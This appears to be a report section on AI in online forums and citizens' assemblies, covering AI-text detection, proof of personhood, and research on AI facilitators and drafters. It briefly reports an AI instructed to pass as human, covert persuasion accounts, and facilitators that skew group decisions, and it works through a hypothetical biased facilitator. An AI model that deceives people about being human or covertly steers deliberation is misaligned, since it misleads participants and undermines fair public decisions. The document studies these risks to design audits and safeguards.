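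### How well people and software recognise AI text

Most people are poor at spotting an AI that is trying to pass as human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, participants chose it over the actual person 73% of the time.

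Experience makes people much better at detecting AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) tested people who often use AI for their own writing. The majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Forum moderators who read AI text every day may develop the same skill. However, a forum comment may have only twenty words to judge, while an article has hundreds, and models have changed since the test.

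Early detection software was unreliable. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that recognised only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it that July. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Text with simple, predictable vocabulary was more likely to be flagged, and people writing in a second language often use such vocabulary.

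The best detectors have since improved greatly. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, although other products did worse. Short texts remain harder because they contain less evidence. Even a perfect detector would identify only who chose the words, so it could not distinguish the opinion the dyslexic man dictated from one an agent invented.

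In 2023, Stack Overflow told its volunteer moderators to stop suspending users in nearly all cases where they only suspected AI use, arguing that they were punishing too many innocent people. The moderators thought this would prevent them from enforcing the site's ban on AI-generated content, and many went on strike from June to August. Both sides had a point, since an unenforceable ban rewards people who break it, and wrongly suspended contributors may never return. They eventually agreed on what would count as evidence.

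### A worked example of false accusations

The share of flagged comments that people wrote depends on both the detector's accuracy and how many of the comments are AI-written. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI comments and 1% of human ones, and a forum runs it on 10,000 comments.

| AI's share of comments | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
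| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 60 | 1.6% |

In the first row, AI wrote 100 of the 10,000 comments, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 human comments, which is 99, so more than half of its flags are wrong. In general, if AI writes a share *p* of the comments, and the detector flags a share *t* of AI comments and a share *f* of human ones, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*).

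The same software may therefore be acceptable on a site full of AI text but unfair on a town forum with little of it. It can also be accurate enough to estimate AI's share of a site's posts but not to justify punishing individual users. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human posts on LinkedIn, its estimate of 40% would barely change, but the people who wrote those posts would still face a false accusation.

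Regular contributors face the greatest risk of a false flag. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written comments and its errors were independent, a resident who wrote 200 comments a year would have an 87% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But the errors are not independent, because a detector that misclassifies someone's style once will probably do so again. Requiring several flags before acting may therefore give little protection to people whose style triggers the error, such as some who write in a second language.

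A forum can reduce the harm by making the first consequence mild. For example, a moderator could ask the resident about a claim in her post before hiding it. Someone who has read the post and meant it can usually explain it, though not always quickly or in fluent English.

### Behaviour and registration

Platforms also look at what accounts do, which matters when the writing doesn't reveal a bot or, as with fake votes, there is no text to analyze. Reddit considers signals such as how fast an account writes, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). It screens accounts from creation and cancels nearly 2 million suspicious votes a day, 24matins reported in *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026).

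Behaviour can also be a misleading sign of automation. PPC Land describes a hypothetical moderator who writes every comment by hand but gets an [App] label for using a script to do routine chores. Reddit also plans to consider users' remarks that somebody seems to be a bot. Opponents could use such remarks to trigger checks on people with unpopular views, and Huffman's announcement included no specific safeguard against this.

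Digg, a revived site where users voted on links, is the clearest case of a forum that could not keep up with bots. It opened to the public in January 2026 and closed in March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers had found the site within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but it still could not trust the votes. He also acknowledged that it was hard to draw people away from their existing communities, so bots were not the only cause of the closure. Reddit survives far more bots, but it has far more staff and users than a new forum does, as well as years of records on how real accounts behave.

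Registration relies on honest operators identifying their bots. Reddit invites developers to register their bots and encourages them to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use. X requires developers who use its API to follow its conditions. When bots are registered, moderators know whom to contact if one malfunctions and can focus on unregistered accounts that appear automated.

An operator who wants to hide will not register. Personal agents are a harder problem because they often work through their user's ordinary account, and perhaps neither the user nor the agent's developer thinks of this as running a bot. X's rules require a user's express consent to automated actions and prohibit software from operating the website as a person would. X can permanently suspend an account that is used this way, so a user who lets an agent operate X through his browser may be risking his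 account without knowing it.

### What proof of personhood can show

When an account looks suspicious, a platform can ask its owner to pass a check. Reddit accepts several kinds, and in October 2026 X began asking suspected bots for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID, as Hutchinson reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). These checks establish different things:

| Check | What it shows | What remains unknown |
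|---|---|---|
| Passkey, which unlocks a login stored on a device | A person probably did something | Whether the same person runs other accounts |
| Selfie video | A live person was probably in front of the camera | Whether that person runs other accounts, unless the platform compares faces |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | A real person holds it and has only one from that issuer | Who the person is, and who writes the posts |
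| Government ID | A particular named person took part | Who writes the posts |

Reddit acknowledges that a passkey gives "no proof of individuality". It calls government ID the least private option and prefers to use it only where the law requires it. A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to combine the proof of individuality that ID provides with the privacy of a passkey. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) require in *Personhood credentials* that an issuer give each person only one credential and that nobody be able to use it to trace that person's activity across sites.

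A credential of this kind typically works in four steps:

1. The issuer checks that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before. World ID, one of the services Reddit names, does this by scanning the iris.
2. The person's phone stores a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching entry to a list of everyone enrolled.
3. When a forum asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that its secret matches some entry on the list, without revealing which. This is called a zero-knowledge proof.
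4. The phone also sends a code calculated from the secret and the forum's name. A person who returns to the same forum produces the same code, so the forum notices a second account. On another site the code is different, so the two sites cannot match their records.

The shop assistant who disagrees with her employer could therefore prove that she is one real person while keeping her pseudonym. She would still have to trust the issuer with her enrolment. People who cannot or will not have their eyes scanned need an alternative. If the issuer makes a mistake, she may find it hard to appeal, because the forum has no information about her that could settle the matter.

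A credential proves that its holder enrolled and that someone with access to her phone answered the forum's request, but it cannot show who writes the posts. If the holder then lets her AI agent use her account, every post the agent writes comes from a verified account. Repeating the check each day would show that she was there each day, but not that she had read anything.

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed Reddit's check because a researcher was behind each of them. This is probably true of passkeys. But the article also says nobody caught the accounts, when Reddit had hidden the posts of most of them. A credential limited to one account per person would have been much harder to get around than a passkey, because the researchers would have needed 13 different people to verify the remaining 13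 accounts.

Proof of personhood is therefore better suited to limiting how much people post than to disclosing which posts come from AI. Under a cap per person, someone who lends an account to an agent uses up her own allowance. In March 2026 World released AgentKit, a tool that lets an agent show it is backed by a verified person. A forum could use something similar to count the agent's posts with its owner's and still label them as AI. People could rent out their credentials, but anyone who wanted ten people's allowances would have to find ten people willing to give theirs up.

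## AI in citizens' assemblies and other organised deliberation

The organiser of a citizens' assembly knows who is taking part, which a forum's moderators struggle to find out. Staff draw the members by lot and check their identities, so nobody can join under several names. A timetable limits how long anyone speaks. A covert AI agent has little chance of getting in, although a member can still ask a chatbot for arguments at home. An AI that the organiser brings in poses a greater risk, because it can influence every table at once and a council or parliament may act on the result.

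### A facilitator that raises missing arguments

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Valeria Vuk, Cristina Sarasua and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a facilitator called ArgumentBot in two experiments. People in Britain discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes in groups of four or five, with 1,786 participants in the first experiment and another 2,611 in the second. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from the answers of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question, such as "Have you considered reliability?", with a short explanation.

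In the second experiment, the bot appeared under four different descriptions:

| How the bot appeared | Distinct arguments per group, excluding the bot's posts |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |
| Moderator | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |

The AI label made no significant difference, though the estimates don't rule out a modest loss. The bot's role seems to have mattered more, since only the two moderator versions had a significant effect on the number of arguments per person in this experiment. The bot raised three arguments in each discussion, and groups mentioned one or two more than they otherwise would have, so much of the gain may be people taking up its points. That would still help an assembly that would otherwise have overlooked them.

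In the second experiment, the bot also made people feel that they had less of a say. They rated everyone's opportunity to contribute 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations lower when it was present, and three of its four versions made the discussion seem less representative. Perceived opportunity did not drop significantly in the first experiment, and members' actual shares of the comments did not change in either experiment. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot interrupted discussions that were already too short, and that people with fringe opinions may have felt ignored because the experts' list left those opinions out.

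### Better decisions and different decisions

A facilitator's effect on the quality of decisions is easiest to measure when a question has a right answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew facts that the other two did not, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In some groups an AI that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI and 32.6% of those without. The rate was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

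Some of this gain may come from agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. But groups whose AI addressed everyone also shared more of the facts that only one member knew. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) likewise found that an AI facilitator drew out more information without making discussions longer.

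Most questions before an assembly have no right answer, so it matters more whether the facilitator favours a side. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide real money among charities. In the larger of their two experiments, 675 people each held three five-minute discussions: one without AI, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but both changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the AI that summarised and 5.5 points less with the AI that stepped in.

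Nobody had told the AI to disfavour that charity. The transcripts suggest that it repeated unusual proposals from individual members, which made those proposals seem more established than they were. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and with nine charities some differences will arise by chance, but chance probably does not explain a difference this statistically clear.

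Participants preferred the discussions with AI, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But messages were no more evenly divided among participants than in discussions without AI. An organiser who only asked members whether the process felt fair would not have learned that participation was no more equal, or that the result had changed.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts common ground

A drafter can have more influence than a facilitator, because it writes the words that a group may adopt. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher. It works in five steps:

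1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model turns these opinions into many candidate statements of what the group thinks.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and the system uses a simulated election to choose which to show. The voting rule stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
4. The group ranks the statements it sees, and a real election picks the winner.
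5. Everyone privately criticises the winner. The system writes revised statements, the group ranks those, and each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator, trained them, and paid them a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system would beat an experienced facilitator.

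Groups also became less divided. The gap between the share who agreed with a policy and the share who disagreed widened by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Views did not converge this way when people only read and rated one another's opinions. But they converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than whether an AI does the drafting.

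On average, the system gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority's influence is an average across the experiments and so is not guaranteed to any particular minority. It looks to voting theory for a rule that would guarantee it.

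Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and heard no expert witnesses. On five of nine questions, groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no significant link between slanted statements and these shifts, but the test was too small to rule one out.

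Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that the participants never answered one another. Their votes therefore cannot show whether they reasoned their way to a shared view or the AI found wording that everyone could accept. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly calls for AI to support the human relationships that deliberation depends on. Volpe, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), questions the goal of consensus, arguing that Habermas never held that deliberation should be organised to produce it.

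Later work on the system partly answers Volpe. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that a statement could set out what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, as an agenda for further discussion or a vote. This would not satisfy Flechtner, because people would still be writing to a machine. An assembly could meet his objection by having members argue face to face first, then using the system only to draft a statement for them to debate and amend.

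### Polis, AI summaries and minority views

Some exercises produce more contributions than anyone could read. Goldberg and colleagues mention conversations on Polis with tens of thousands of participants and millions of votes. In early 2025, Bowling Green in Kentucky used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results.

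Any resident could join, so this was not a citizens' assembly, but its division of labour would suit one. Residents supplied the ideas anonymously, people screened them, and only residents voted. The AI could influence only the account of what residents had said, which anyone could compare with the votes.

Polis can also connect an assembly with the wider public. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, notes that Polis was used alongside Austria's citizens' climate council and reports that Dutch ministries are testing their own version. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes a project in which people used Polis to set priorities for AI policy, a language model summarised their arguments, and a second round of deliberation turned one priority into guidelines.

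AI summaries can leave out people who disagree with the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this by having 18 models summarise 1,000 opinions from Americans on two questions. Some of these people had said that their view differed from most people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented these minority opinions up to 0.08 points less well on tariffs and about 0.02 less well on how AI changes life. When the researchers instead used software to find opinions with unusual content, the gaps averaged 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap.

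A difference of 0.08 is about as large as the gap between the best and worst models' overall scores, so changing models may not solve the problem. But another AI produced these scores, and its ratings matched people's only moderately well. Some self-described minority opinions were also vague, which makes them harder to represent. Polis can partly help, because it identifies groups of voters who disagree with one another. An organiser can ask for a separate summary of each group's views and have members of that group correct it.

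### Agents that stand in for citizens

Low and colleagues argue that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, even with an AI mediator. A stand-in agent would spare them this work. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment on AI policy preferred to speak for themselves, but not by a wide margin. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining a discussion, 6.9 for being represented by an agent, and 6.1 for leaving the decision to a single AI. They considered the first two about equally fair.

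Participants generally thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". An earlier test with simulated people suggests why. In 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents, the stand-ins reached agreement in the first round in which they were allowed to finish. The researchers got lasting disagreement only after they changed the task to dividing a fixed budget.

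An AI agent can repeat a person's opinion correctly and still not argue or change its mind as that person would. Flechtner compared groups of five AI agents with people in real assemblies on the same 12 topics. One of his measures is how well members' policy preferences fit their reasons. It is highest when any two members differ over policy as much as they differ in their concerns, so that members with the same concerns favour the same policies.

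| | People in assemblies | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between members' views beforehand | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance after discussion | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| Improvement in the fit between reasons and preferences | 0.099 | 0.029 at most |

The AI groups were as polite as people and gave reasons about as well, but they started with a third of the variety, and discussion did not bring them closer together. These agents represented nobody in particular, so the comparison is more relevant to replacing an assembly with AI than to giving each member an agent. In a smaller trial, Flechtner gave agents values taken from real members' answers. These agents started further apart than people do, but discussion did not improve the fit between their reasons and preferences. People had mostly adjusted their preferences to suit their reasons, while the agents adjusted their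 reasons and kept their preferences.

That trial had only 60 discussions, used models that are now a year old, and did not let the agents interview anyone. It still gives an assembly a reason to let a stand-in state an absent member's view, but not compromise or vote on her behalf. Agents that agree too easily would undo the mix of views that the lottery is meant to provide.

### What citizens think of AI in deliberation

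Organisers also have to persuade people to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans about twelve tasks, such as summarising arguments, checking facts and translating. Each person saw six of them, three done by an AI and three by a human. When an AI did the task, people were less willing to take part than when a human did, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected the discussion to be worse, by about 0.22. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty".

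People particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments or combine opinions, which researchers tend to consider its most promising uses. They did not mind AI checking facts, although its mistakes there could do more harm. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI, or who thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour, had little or no objection to its use.

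The survey asked about hypothetical events, whereas participants in the experiments with ArgumentBot and the charity facilitators had used the AI. An AI label hardly mattered in the ArgumentBot experiment, and people preferred having the AI in the charity experiment. Experience may reduce the penalty, but those participants had already agreed to take part. An assembly could lose sceptics when they read the invitation, and end up with members who trust AI more than the public does. Organisers already balance assemblies by age, sex and education. If an AI will have an important role, they should also balance attitudes to AI and offer tables without one.

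### The three rules in an assembly

Assembly members can already see that the AI is an AI, so labelling it as one adds little. They need to know which model it is, what instructions it has, who wrote any list of arguments it uses, and what it says at other tables. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sketches a "democratic system card" for the Habermas Machine that could serve as a model. The card includes, for instance, a warning that the system does not inform participants about the subject. The organiser should send such a card with the invitation and publish it with the recommendations, because the result also affects people outside the assembly. The AI should also speak to the whole table, since nobody else can check what it tells one member privately. Córdova and colleagues' results suggest that this would not reduce accuracy.

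In organised deliberation, the limit on volume becomes an allowance of speaking time. As on a forum, it has to limit the length of messages as well as their number. In the smaller of Parisi and colleagues' experiments, groups with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini exchanged about 16 messages per discussion. The AI sent five of them but wrote 85% of the words. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget for AI stand-ins too.

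A ban on persuasion makes little sense for an AI facilitator, since any argument it raises may change someone's mind. A workable alternative is to require that it not favour a side in what it raises, repeats or leaves out. Someone other than the organiser or the developer should check this. For example, a council that organises an assembly about its high street has an interest in the outcome if it has already spent money on plans.

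### A facilitator that shifts the vote

Suppose a town draws 100 residents by lot to decide whether to close the high street to cars. At each of their 20 tables, an AI raises three arguments that nobody has mentioned. It says nothing false and recommends nothing, but 40 of its 60 arguments favour closure. Closure wins by 53 votes to 47. If the arguments had been evenly split, closure would have lost by 49 to 51.

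Disclosing the AI's instructions might not reveal a bias in what it chooses. The instructions could tell it to choose at random, as ArgumentBot's did, but a language model may still choose some options more often than others. A speaking limit would not help either, because three short questions take almost no time. Catching the bias therefore depends on the audit.

An audit that leaves the AI out of half the tables and compares the votes can reliably detect only large differences in an assembly of 100 people. With 50 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. The organiser would need about 2,500 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, and more if people at the same table influence one another. The organiser could run a test that large before the assembly, with paid volunteers, but not during it.

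The AI's choices are much easier to audit. If each argument were equally likely to favour either side, a split of 40 to 20 or worse would occur only about 1% of the time, so the record of a single assembly would be enough to raise suspicion. The auditor would also have to check which arguments were missing at each table, because a fair facilitator would mostly raise points for closure if residents had already made most of the case against it. The organiser can remove the AI's discretion by having ordinary software choose at random from the missing arguments.

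Drawing arguments by lot does not correct an unfair list. If the list contains eight arguments for closure and four against, and none has come up yet, about 40 of 60 arguments drawn will be for closure, and an audit of the draw will find nothing wrong. Both campaigns and the members should therefore see the list beforehand and be able to add to it. The two sides need not have equal numbers of arguments, because one may have more good ones, and padding the other would also mislead people.

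A shift in the vote is not in itself evidence of unfairness. If members changed their minds because the AI pointed out that ambulances use the high street, the assembly worked as intended. They would have a legitimate complaint if someone had selected what they heard and they could not check or answer it. If the auditor discovers this only after the vote, members can still hear the neglected arguments and vote again, provided the organiser has left time.
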